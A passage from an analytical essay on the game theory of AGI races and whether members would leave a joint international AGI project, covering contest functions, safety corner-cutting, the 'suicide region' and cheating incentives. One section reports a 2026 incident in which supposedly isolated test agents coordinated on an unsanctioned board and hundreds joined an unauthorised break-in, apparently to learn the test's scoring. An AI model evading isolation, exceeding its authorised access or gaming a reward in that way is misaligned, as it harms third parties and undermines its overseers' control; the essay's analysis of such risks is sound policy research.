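The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is. At r = 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever it commits. At r = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources committed. As r grows without limit, the side that commits more resources becomes certain to win. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" if r is 1 or more and "poor-rewarding" if it is less.

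Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of x to y. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) contrasted it with formulas that depend on the difference, x − y. The usual version is a logistic curve, which Roussel and colleagues also use in their model of an AI race. Suppose resources of 60 against 40 give the stronger side a 60 percent chance of winning under both formulas. If both sides double their resources, Tullock's formula still gives 60 percent, but the logistic curve gives 69 percent, because the gap has grown from 20 to 40.

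For AI, the two formulas may be equivalent. If each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of capability, a logistic curve applied to the gap in capability is identical to Tullock's formula applied to computing power.

Decisiveness measures how much an edge in resources improves the odds of winning, while the winner's advantage, W, measures how much better it is to win than to lose. A contest can be high in one and low in the other. A lottery with one jackpot has a W of 1 but is not very decisive, because someone who buys twice as many tickets is only twice as likely to win. A friendly chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner is extremely decisive but has a low W, because almost nothing depends on the result.

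The phrase "winner-take-all" is also confusing because it has two meanings. Díaz-García, Bullo and Marden (2024), in *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games*, use it for a rule under which the slightest edge guarantees victory, so r is infinite. Dickson (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, uses it for a contest in which one player gets the whole prize, so W is 1. An AGI race could be winner-take-all in Dickson's sense even if the winner is decided mostly by chance.

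### When resources are fixed

Suppose two members have resources of 60 and 40, and neither can get more. The table uses the worked example with W = 1 and C = 0, in which staying is worth 0.475 to each member.

| Decisiveness, r | Stronger member's chance | Leaving is worth, to the stronger | Leaving is worth, to the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.418 | 0.332 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.460 | 0.290 |
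| 3 | 77% | 0.606 | 0.144 |

The stronger member leaves once the contest's decisiveness, r, passes about 1.2. The weaker member never wants to leave, and the more decisive the contest, the more it would lose from a race. The larger the stronger member's edge, the less decisive the contest has to be for it to leave. The threshold is 2.4 when the split is 55 to 45 and falls to 0.35 when it is 80 to 20.

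When there are more than two members, a more decisive contest also makes it matter more how the others react to one leaving. Suppose one member has 40 units of resources and three others have 20 each. At r = 1, the large member would win 40 percent of the time whether the others pooled their resources or raced separately. At r = 3, it would win 73 percent of the time against three separate programs but only 23 percent against a united one.

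*On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) found a similar pattern among three players with fixed strengths. Two of them ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns, which in Tullock's formula means an r above 1, and the weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. So a more decisive contest makes leaving more attractive to a front-runner, but it also gives the remaining members a strong reason to stay together. This protects the project only if the front-runner has less than half of all the resources. If it has more, the remaining members are weaker even when united, and a higher r helps the leaver.

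Konrad and Morath (2018) also find that strong players have an incentive to stand alone, at least when nobody infers anything from the choice. If rivals do treat standing alone as a sign of strength, a weak player may stand alone as a bluff to discourage their effort.

### When spending responds

States can also choose how much to spend, and here a more decisive contest can make leaving less attractive. Let V be the value of the prize, and suppose that each unit of effort costs one unit of money. With Tullock's formula, a side that spends x raises its chance of winning by about r·p(1−p)/x for each extra unit. It keeps spending until that gain, multiplied by V, is worth no more than the unit it costs, which happens at

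x = r·V·p(1−p).

Two equal sides each have p = ½, so each spends rV/4. Their efforts cancel out and each still wins half the time. What each can expect, net of its spending, is

V/2 − rV/4 = V(½ − r/4).

Each side's expected payoff falls from 0.375V at r = 0.5 to 0.25V at r = 1 and to zero at r = 2, where the two sides together spend as much as the prize is worth. Economists call this loss of the prize's value to spending dissipation. Above r = 2, the formula gives a negative payoff. A side could avoid that by spending nothing, so the formula no longer describes what the two sides would do.

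Each side would get half of a joint project, worth V/2, without any of this spending. If the loser keeps 1−W, the two sides compete only for W, and racing costs each rW/4. When r and W are both 1, this cost is 0.25, five times the 0.05 that the worked example allowed for a solo program.

The two results differ because a more decisive contest both magnifies an existing edge and raises the return on extra spending. When resources are fixed, only the first effect operates. The two sides' chances of winning always add up to 1, so a higher r moves value from the weaker side to the stronger. When the sides are equal, there is no edge to magnify, so a higher r only increases spending.

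Both effects operate when the sides are unequal and free to spend. Suppose the stronger side gets 1.5 units of effort for each unit of money, while the weaker side gets one. As the contest becomes more decisive, with r rising from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5, the stronger side's net payoff falls from 0.43V to 0.36V to 0.31V, so it would prefer an equal share of the project at all three values. But if its advantage is four to one, its payoff rises from 0.56V at r = 0.5 to 0.64V at r = 1. The weaker side spends little because it is unlikely to win, so the stronger side does not have to spend much either. Around r = 1, greater decisiveness starts to help the stronger side when its advantage reaches about 2.1 to 1, and it starts to prefer leaving an equal project at about 2.4 to 1.

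Whether spending counts as a loss depends on what else a state could do with its resources. Díaz-García and colleagues show that, at r = 1, players with fixed budgets commit the same effort as players who have unlimited budgets but pay a suitable price for each unit. Only the players who pay for each unit end up poorer. A state that races with its AI chips loses nothing if they would otherwise have sat idle, but it does lose something if it would have used them for medical research.

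A very large prize makes it more realistic to treat each side's resources as fixed. Suppose AGI were worth one year of the world's output. At r = 1, each of two equal sides would want to spend a quarter of that, which is about what the United States produces in a year. Even spread over five years, this would take a fifth of American output each year. States would probably run short of chips, electricity and engineers well before they had spent as much as they wanted. Once both sides have reached their limits, greater decisiveness can't make them spend more, and it mainly improves the odds of the side with more resources.

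### How the others react

The number of members matters too. Suppose there are n identical members, with r = 1 and linear costs, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last. If everyone stays, each gets V/n. If one leaves and the others pool their effort as a single side, the race has two equal sides and the leaver gets V/4. This exceeds V/n when n is more than 4, so a project of five or more equal members fails the internal-stability test.

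If the project instead collapses into n separate programs, each spends V(n−1)/n² and is left with V/n². That is always less than V/n, so no member gains by leaving. With nine members, as in Forethought's plan, the separate programs would together spend eight-ninths of the prize's value competing for it.

The remaining members could also stay together but each decide alone how much to contribute. Each would then bear the full cost of its own effort for only a fraction of the prize, so all would contribute too little. The leaver would get V((n−1)/n)². In a nine-member project, the leaver would outspend the other eight combined by eight to one and win eight times out of nine.

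These payoffs depend on how the cost of effort is modelled. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) uses linear costs. *When does universal peace prevail?* (Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, 2002), an early version of an article published in 2006, uses quadratic costs, so doubling effort quadruples its cost. The table applies both assumptions to nine equal members, for each of whom staying is worth 0.11V.

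| What the other eight do | Leaver gets, with linear costs | Leaver gets, with quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pool their effort as one side | 0.25V | 0.16V |
| Stay together but don't coordinate | 0.79V | 0.38V |
| Split into separate programs | 0.01V | 0.06V |

Quadratic costs favour the larger group, because eight small efforts cost less than one large effort of the same total size. A member still gains by leaving in the same situations. If the remaining members coordinate, leaving is beneficial in a project of five or more members, and if they don't, it is beneficial in a project of three or more. Leaving is never beneficial if the project collapses.

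All these results require that any member can match the others' spending, which is hard to believe of the Netherlands or New Zealand. If nine members each have a fixed ninth of the resources and one leaves while the other eight unite, the leaver wins 11 percent of the time at r = 1, the same as its equal share, and 0.2 percent at r = 3. But at r = 0.5 it wins 26 percent of the time, so a contest that depends mostly on luck could tempt small members to leave.

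The prize may also be something, like new medicines, that members can share without using it up. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, surveys models in which each member's benefit can shrink quickly or slowly as the group grows. In his version with linear costs, nine members who don't coordinate their effort would all stay if each got at least about 46 percent of what a sole owner would get.

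Disagreements over what values AGI should have are closer to a second model in Bloch and colleagues' paper. Players are evenly spaced along a line of possible policies, and each loses more the further the chosen policy is from its own position. The winning group adopts the policy at its midpoint. With three players, one at the end of the line loses 0.5 if everyone stays together. If it leaves, it loses 0.49 when the other two don't coordinate and 0.55 when they do. If the remaining players coordinate, a player at the end of the line never gains by leaving, however many players there are. So a member with unusual values does not necessarily have a strong reason to leave.

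### Would the others stay together?

Bloch and colleagues and Sánchez-Pagés both try to predict this reaction instead of assuming it. In their models, players take turns proposing groups, and each foresees what later players will do. With quadratic costs, once any group has formed, everyone left over goes alone. The first player knows that if it leaves, everyone else will go alone too, so the only equilibrium is a single group of everyone. With linear costs and equal shares, Sánchez-Pagés finds instead that one player leaves and the rest stay together.

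His result depends on the remaining players being indifferent after the first one leaves, since each gets V/n² whether they stay together without coordinating or split up. If sharing the prize becomes more wasteful, they do better by splitting. In an example with five players and a prize of 100, where sharing wastes some of the prize, each player gets 9 if all stay together. If one left and the other four stayed together, the leaver would get 79 and the others 1.1 each. The four would get 4 each by splitting up, so they would split. The first player foresees this and stays, because it would also get only 4 after the split.

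The ability to coordinate instead breaks the tie in favor of staying united. With linear costs, each remaining member gets V/(4(n−1)) if they act as one, which is better than V/n² whenever n is above 2. A joint project with a common budget and fixed shares would probably find this easier than a loose alliance, so a leaver should not count on the project collapsing. It should not count on facing a single rival for long either. With nine members, the eight who remain get about 0.03V each, but one who followed the first leaver out would get V/9 if the other seven stayed united. The first leaver would then also get V/9, the same share it gave up.

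Alliances also have weaknesses that help a leaver. Konrad, in *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, surveys several of them, including free-riding and the hold-up problem, in which allies hold back because they expect to lose out when the prize is divided. Bloch reports that such models make alliances look so unattractive that Konrad has called their existence a paradox. *Brothers in Arms* (2010), however, describes an experiment in which allies free-rode far less than the theory predicted, even without contact or communication, although their solidarity could quickly disappear once the outside enemy had gone. A member that leaves becomes an outside enemy to the others, so the 0.79V in the table is probably too optimistic about leaving.

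Other states may also intervene. In an example from Díaz-García and colleagues, players A and B each have a budget of 6 and compete for a prize worth 2. B also competes with C, whose budget is 1, for a prize worth 10. If A gives C one unit of its budget, B has to divert resources to its contest with C, and A's expected payoff rises from 1.77 to 1.86. Similarly, a state with no AGI program of its own might help the project against a leaver if that state and the leaver were competing over something else.

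Bloch and colleagues consider only single departures and rule out side payments, which could persuade an unhappy member to stay. They are also somewhat dissatisfied with how rarely their model predicts conflict, and suspect that group identity, which the model omits, plays a large part in real conflicts. These are reasons for some caution in applying their optimism about the full group to rival states.

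### Does a research race work like this?

Researchers apply contest functions to research and development, and Tullock's formula fits one kind of research exactly. Suppose AGI needs a single breakthrough, and the two sides' chances of making it in any given month are proportional to x^r and y^r, however long they have been trying. The probability that the first side makes the breakthrough before the second is then x^r/(x^r + y^r).

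But AGI may need a series of advances. Suppose one side makes 60 percent of the advances and the other 40 percent, in random order, and the winner is the first to complete the whole series without copying the other. The stronger side wins 60 percent of the time if AGI takes one advance, 68 percent if it takes three and 81 percent if it takes ten, because luck evens out over a longer series. A contest over ten advances is as decisive as one with an r of about 3.6. A state that expects AGI to come from steadily enlarging today's systems should therefore expect a more decisive contest than a state that thinks AGI still needs a brilliant idea. Nobody has measured r for AGI, and governments could reasonably disagree about whether it is above or below 1.

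Tullock's formula also leaves out any head start, since it includes only what each side commits to the contest. A front-runner that has already completed four of the ten steps is more likely to win than its resources alone would suggest.

Rent-seeking models treat spending as waste, while an AI race would leave behind data centres and useful software. Under linear costs, these by-products don't reduce net dissipation, because they lead each side to spend more. If every unit spent returns half a unit in by-products, each side spends twice as much and ends up with the same net payoff. By-products would help only if something else limited spending.

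Rent-seeking contestants compete for a prize that exists whatever they do. In an AGI race, spending could also affect how soon the prize arrives and whether it arrives safely, and Tullock's formula includes neither effect.

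## Could the risk of losing control make winning a losing bet?

A contest success function gives a state's chance of building AGI first, but leaves out the chance that the winner then loses control of it. To account for this, the worked example assumed a 15 percent risk of disaster in a race and a 5 percent risk in a joint project. Whether the front-runner should stay in the joint project depends heavily on the gap between these two risks.

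### Why close rivals cut safety

Armstrong and colleagues built a model that later ones, such as Roussel and colleagues', start from. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Going from total safety to no precautions therefore raises a team's score as much as one extra unit of capability would, but makes disaster certain if the team wins.

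Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can still overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth s(1−e), where e is its enmity towards the leader. Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > s(1−e), which means s > Δ/e.

So the leader can take precautions only up to s = Δ/e. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of Δ = 0.2, it is certain to win but then causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. A lead of 0.5 cuts that risk to 50 percent.

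The same reasoning applies to a front-runner that leaves a joint project, with W in place of enmity and C = 0. It is certain to win, and its payoff is Δ/W, capped at 1, minus the 0.05 cost of a solo program. At W = 1, an equal stake in the project is worth 0.475, so the front-runner leaves only if its lead is above 0.525. At W = 0.4, a lead of about 0.32 is enough. When the risks were fixed, a larger W gave the front-runner more reason to leave. Here it gives less, because a laggard with more to lose takes more risks to win, and the leader has to give up more of its own precautions to stay ahead.

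The model exaggerates this effect, since skimping on safety is the only way to get ahead in it. A front-runner that could widen its lead by buying more chips would have less need to skimp on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more. The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams when skill and corner-cutting matter about equally.

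| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

This matters if a joint project breaks up. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams into joint projects to reduce both the number of competitors and the hostility between them. But former partners would know a great deal about each other's systems and staff, so a race between them would be closer to the bottom row than the top one. Unless working together had made them less hostile, their race could be more dangerous than one between states that had never cooperated.

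The model leaves out one way that speed adds to the danger. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. They add that a test showing a system to be dangerous is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

### The Manhattan Trap

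If racing is this dangerous, a state might do better not to race even if it expects to win. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They grant the proposals' two assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, and that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival.

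They argue that both assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has good reason to attack the winner's data centres before the system is finished. If the winner does finish the system, it may lose control of it. And if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own government, destroying the democracy that the United States meant to defend.

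The argument about losing control is that a system able to defeat every military on earth would do the greatest possible harm if it escaped, because it would threaten even its owner's survival. An escape would also be more likely, because a state could gain such a decisive advantage only if capabilities rose very fast. If they rose slowly, rivals would catch up or intervene. Methods for controlling one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one, and fast progress would leave little time to develop new methods.

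Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race. They infer that states could keep an agreement even if verification were far from perfect.

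#### If a state thinks control is easy

That conclusion depends on how dangerous each state thinks its own program is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood of losing control. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 percent confident of controlling it. It also thinks China has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one.

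In this example, a state that cares only about survival does better by racing whenever the chance that its rival will build the system exceeds its own chance of losing control. A state that puts its chance of losing control at 10 percent must be at least 90 percent sure that its rival is holding back to hold back too, and at 1 percent it must be 99 percent sure. Imperfect checks on a rival may therefore be good enough for states that are frightened of their own systems, but a state confident of keeping control needs almost perfect ones.

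A confident state may also want more than survival. Suppose life without superintelligence is worth 1, winning is worth 1.2 and any catastrophe is worth 0. A state that puts its risk of disaster at 10 percent expects 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 from racing alone, so it would race even if it trusted its rival completely. At a 20 percent risk it would expect 0.96, so it would hold back if it trusted its rival. At the 10 percent risk, the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, the same change that Abraham and colleagues found when the gain from accelerating exceeds the harm.

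Katzke and Futerman could reply that nobody should expect to easily control a system powerful enough to defeat every army. This is a good reason for doubt, but a government could believe without contradiction that its control methods would keep working as capabilities rose. It would still face the dangers of war and a coup, though an autocrat who expected to control the system personally might see a coup as a benefit.

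The project could break up even if only one member were confident of keeping control. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If three members were able to race, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that control was easy, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one did.

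### The suicide region

The "suicide region", where states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, suggests nearly the opposite of Katzke and Futerman's conclusion. The payoffs in Tan's model show how large the region is and what would eliminate it.

Two identical rivals are near the end of a race. AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. An unsafe system costs each side D, whichever of them deployed it. The follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are

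- leader: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1−π)D.

The disaster terms cancel, so leading is better than following once V exceeds

V_P = I / [(1−2S)π].

For leading to be worth more than zero, however, V has to exceed

V_S = [I + (1−π)D] / [(1−S)π],

which does depend on D. The suicide region lies between V_P and V_S.

For example, suppose deploying costs 1, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, each side loses 20 in a disaster, and the follower gets nothing. Each side wants to lead once V passes 1.25, but leading has a positive expected value only above 6.25. At V = 4, the leader's expected payoff is −1.8 and the follower's is −4. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the upper threshold to 11.25 and leaves the lower one at 1.25, so the suicide region between them grows.

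Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The harm from a disaster therefore counts only against striking, so fear of it deters the state. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only above 6.25.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The rivals are risk-neutral, suffer equally from a disaster and are equally likely to cause one. Most importantly, a state that waits becomes the follower of a rival that deploys the same system with the same risk, so neither side can ensure that nobody deploys. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, whereas the countries in Abraham and colleagues' paper are still deciding whether to start one. Tan also has the value of AGI fluctuate randomly over time, but acknowledges that this affects neither threshold.

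The saviour premium can make things worse when the risks are unequal. Suppose a state thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent. With the same costs as before, it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, because deploying would cost 1 and reduce its expected loss from disaster by 1.

Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. The suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches

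S* = (1−π)D / [I + 2(1−π)D],

which is 44 percent in the example. The loser then gets four-fifths of what the winner gets, so W has fallen to 0.2. As the cost of disaster grows, the required share approaches one half. Tan suggests guaranteeing it through a windfall clause, a promise to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break that promise, and its rivals know this. A joint project is more believable, because members receive their votes and their access while they can still resist.

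### When does the cost of disaster count?

The exit inequality reconciles the two arguments because the harm from a disaster affects the decision to leave only through the extra risk that leaving creates, d_R − d_J. This difference is large for Katzke and Futerman, who assume that restraint by both sides removes most of the danger, and zero in Tan's model.

Most real cases would lie in between. Suppose there is some chance that an outsider will race whether the front-runner stays or leaves. If it does, the risk of disaster is 15 percent either way. Otherwise, the risk is 5 percent if the front-runner stays and 15 percent if the front-runner leaves, as before. The table uses W = 1 and keeps the other terms of the worked example fixed.

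| Chance that an outsider races anyway | Extra risk from leaving | The front-runner stays if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 0.7 |
| 50% | 5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 2 points | 5.5 |
| 90% | 1 point | 11.5 |
| 100% | none | never stays |

The first column can change, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to race. A state that races convinces others that they must race too, and holding back makes them less likely to do so. A front-runner that ignores this will underestimate how much danger it adds by leaving the joint project.

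Even a large extra risk of losing control may not keep the front-runner in the project if its leaders dread defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. In the worked example, too, if a disaster is no worse than defeat (C = 0), the front-runner leaves the project whenever the risk in a race is below 25 percent. At C = 5, it leaves only if that risk is below about 7.5 percent, which is 2.5 points above the project's risk.

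Because only the difference in risk between a race and the joint project affects the front-runner's choice, better safety research can weaken the project. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety techniques with rivals, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Suppose sharing lowers the risk of disaster from 15 to 8 percent in a race and from 5 to 3 percent in the project. With W = 1 and C = 1, the front-runner would have stayed before sharing. After sharing, leaving is worth 0.514 and staying 0.455, so it leaves. The risk of disaster then rises from 5 to 8 percent, even though each option has become safer. Sharing is still worthwhile if a race would have happened anyway.

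### Expert estimates and the incidents of 2026

Experts disagree widely about the total risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

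The survey is three years old, and AI researchers have no special expertise in forecasting catastrophes. Its answers also give little indication of how much leaving the joint project would add to the risk. Two governments could agree that the total risk is 10 percent but disagree about whether leaving would add most of it or none.

More recent evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that the company took until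 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. It is a reason to doubt that control is easy, but it is weaker evidence of a coming takeover, because METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Tan predicted that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity, would not stop a race. They might persuade states that a catastrophe would do more harm, but the amount of harm cancels out. They could also lower states' confidence in safety, which cancels out only partly. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in the example above, the value at which each side wants to deploy would rise from 1.25 to 2. But the value at which deploying is worthwhile would rise from 6.25 to 22, so the suicide region would still grow.

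The American government's response is broadly consistent with Tan's prediction. By mid-September, President Trump was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues note that his administration opposes regulation partly for fear of losing ground to competitors, and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The autumn talks show that Washington and Beijing have since become more willing to discuss the danger, but neither has agreed to limit its own development because of it. It is unclear how much of this change the Hugging Face attack caused.

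### Would a joint project be any safer?

So far we have assumed that the joint project has a lower risk than a race. How much lower it needs to be depends on the other terms. With W = 1, C = 1 and a race risk of 15 percent, the front-runner stays only if the project's risk is below 7 percent. Nobody has run such a project, so there is no record to show whether its risk would be that low.

The main reason to expect a joint project to be safer is that it could slow down without losing to another member. But Forethought's version would also fund much larger training runs. If the project used the extra computing power to advance as fast as possible, safety researchers could have less time than they would in a race.

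Going slowly has drawbacks too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, and that such systems could do some of the research themselves. Slowing the project would then also delay the work that makes it safe. They reply that researchers would still have longer with each generation of AI, and that many of the precautions are political, such as passing laws and negotiating agreements, which take time however capable the AI systems are.

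Aschenbrenner argues that a single country with a healthy lead could also be careful, by spending part of that lead on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him, because a leader whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity can take every precaution. Katzke and Futerman object that a large lead invites attack. A rival is likely to refrain from attacking the leader's data centres only if it thinks it can still win, and in a race that close the leader has no time to spare for safety.

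Merging teams doesn't always reduce the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If skill matters six times as much as corner-cutting and enmity is 0.5, merging five teams into two raises the probability of disaster from about 0.5 percent to about 2 percent. Merging all five into one, however, would end the race.

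A joint project could keep control of its system and still end badly for some of its members. Katzke and Futerman's worry about a coup applies to whoever runs the project. A smaller founder that doubts Forethought's safeguards against an American takeover should add the chance of a takeover to its estimate of d_J, while the United States might leave it out.

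## When during development is a member most tempted to leave?

A project that passes the stability test today may fail it later, as AGI gets closer or as members become less able to see each other's work.

### A race that two countries enter once

In the one-shot version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, two identical countries choose between caution and acceleration without knowing each other's choice, and exactly one of them builds AGI. Four quantities decide whether accelerating pays:

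- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
- x is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerated one, and is less than one half.
- c is the harm that each country suffers if either of them accelerates.

If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 1−x, so it pays if

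(0.5−x)(A−B) > c.

When this holds, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do.

Let x = 0.2, A = 10, B = 2 and c = 1.4. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay cautious | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Accelerate | 7.0 | 4.6 |

A country that accelerates alone gains 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and loses 1.4, for a net gain of 1.0. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 4.6 each, instead of the 6 each would get if neither did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar reason why a country might break an agreement: the developer keeps most of the benefits, while everyone shares the catastrophic risks.

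### As AGI gets closer

In the repeated version, the game ends when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Let p_n be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Until it arrives, the countries also earn something from ordinary AI products. Each gets C_n per round if both are cautious, while a country that accelerates alone gets F_n.

Suppose each country picks one course and keeps to it until AGI arrives. The expected number of rounds before that is p_n/(1−p_n). A country that accelerates gets its net gain once, when AGI arrives, but loses C_n − F_n in every round before then. Mutual caution is stable if

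((1−p_n)/p_n) × [(0.5−x)(A−B) − c] < C_n − F_n.

The bracket is 1.0 in the example. If p_n = 0.9, the countries expect nine rounds before AGI, so caution has to yield only 0.11 more per round. If p_n = 0.5, they expect one round, and caution has to yield 1.0 more. The closer AGI seems, the larger this per-round gain must be to keep a country from racing.

In a joint project, C_n − F_n would include whatever a leaver gives up before AGI arrives, such as access to its partners' chips and the project's early products. If a member could sell better products sooner on its own, C_n − F_n could be negative, and caution would then never be stable in the example.

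Abraham and colleagues keep p_n constant and leave a changing probability to future work, so their two values of p_n describe two different races rather than two stages of one race. A member that saw AGI approaching would also think ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both countries accelerate in that round because there is no future cooperation left to protect. Since they foresee this, they also accelerate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Similarly, if every member expected a project to break up on a known date, it could break up at once. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the date is uncertain.

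### When retaliation comes too late

The stability condition above includes no punishment. In most repeated games, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. But AGI is won only once, so if a member cheats and wins before its partner responds, the partner has no later round in which to punish it.

Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger", under which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If the payoffs are the same as before and interim returns don't depend on what the countries do, a country that accelerates secretly can expect 7.0 if AGI arrives before its partner responds and 4.6 if it arrives afterwards. Staying cautious is worth 6. A country therefore gains by cheating if the chance that AGI arrives before its partner responds is above 58 percent.

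The table shows what this means if each round lasts a year.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given year | Yearly advantage that caution needs without retaliation | With retaliation, cheating pays if partners take longer to respond than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 8.3 years |
| 20% | 0.25 | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 1.0 | 15 months |
| 80% | 4.0 | 6.5 months |

While AGI is distant, even slow inspectors can deter cheating. Near the end of development, where Tan's suicide region also lies, a delay of a few months in detecting cheating could make it worthwhile.

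The last column probably overstates how effective retaliation is. In the model, accelerating changes who builds AGI first but not when it arrives. If accelerating also made AGI arrive sooner, partners would have less time to respond. The model also assumes that a partner restores even odds as soon as it accelerates too. If the cheat instead kept a 60 percent chance of winning after its partner responded, it would need only a 38 percent chance of AGI arriving before that response for accelerating to be worthwhile. If it kept more than a 67.5 percent chance of winning, it would gain from accelerating even if its partner responded immediately.

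### A race without a finish line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously, rather than competing for a single prize, and can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research makes AI safe up to a certain capability, and this threshold rises at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' maximum speed. If the leading firm goes past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises, which carries no risk.

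Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20 percent a year (α) and lowers its rival's by 10 percent (β), and that the safe speed is half the maximum. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow (1−g)(α−β) = 5 percentage points a year faster. If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm that races too gains (1−g)α = 10 points. The outcome depends on how these gains compare with the "effective hazard", the constant yearly risk that would make racing as costly as the model's changing risk does:

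- Below 5 percent, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because both firms do better in a race.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, pacing and racing are both equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the leader's system creates the danger.

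Threatening a permanent race after any breach doesn't lower the 5 percent threshold, since a firm that prefers racing has no reason to fear a race. Between 5 and 10 percent, a joint project might hold together only because each member expects the others to stay, so a rumour of a secret program could break it up.

Faster safety progress favours pacing in this model. If the safe speed rose to 90 percent of the maximum, the two thresholds would fall to 1 and 2 percent. In the worked example of the exit inequality, by contrast, sharing safety techniques made the front-runner leave because it made racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh include that effect, but in their model better safety also lets careful firms go faster, so they give up less by holding back. This second effect outweighs the first under their assumption that risk rises less and less steeply as capability moves further past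 the threshold.

In their model, restraint fails at a different point, when capability is far past the threshold. The firms then race on because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to danger for too long. If capability is only slightly past the threshold, they can pause until safety catches up. The risky moment for a joint project might therefore come when its systems are far ahead of its safety research, even if AGI is still a long way off.

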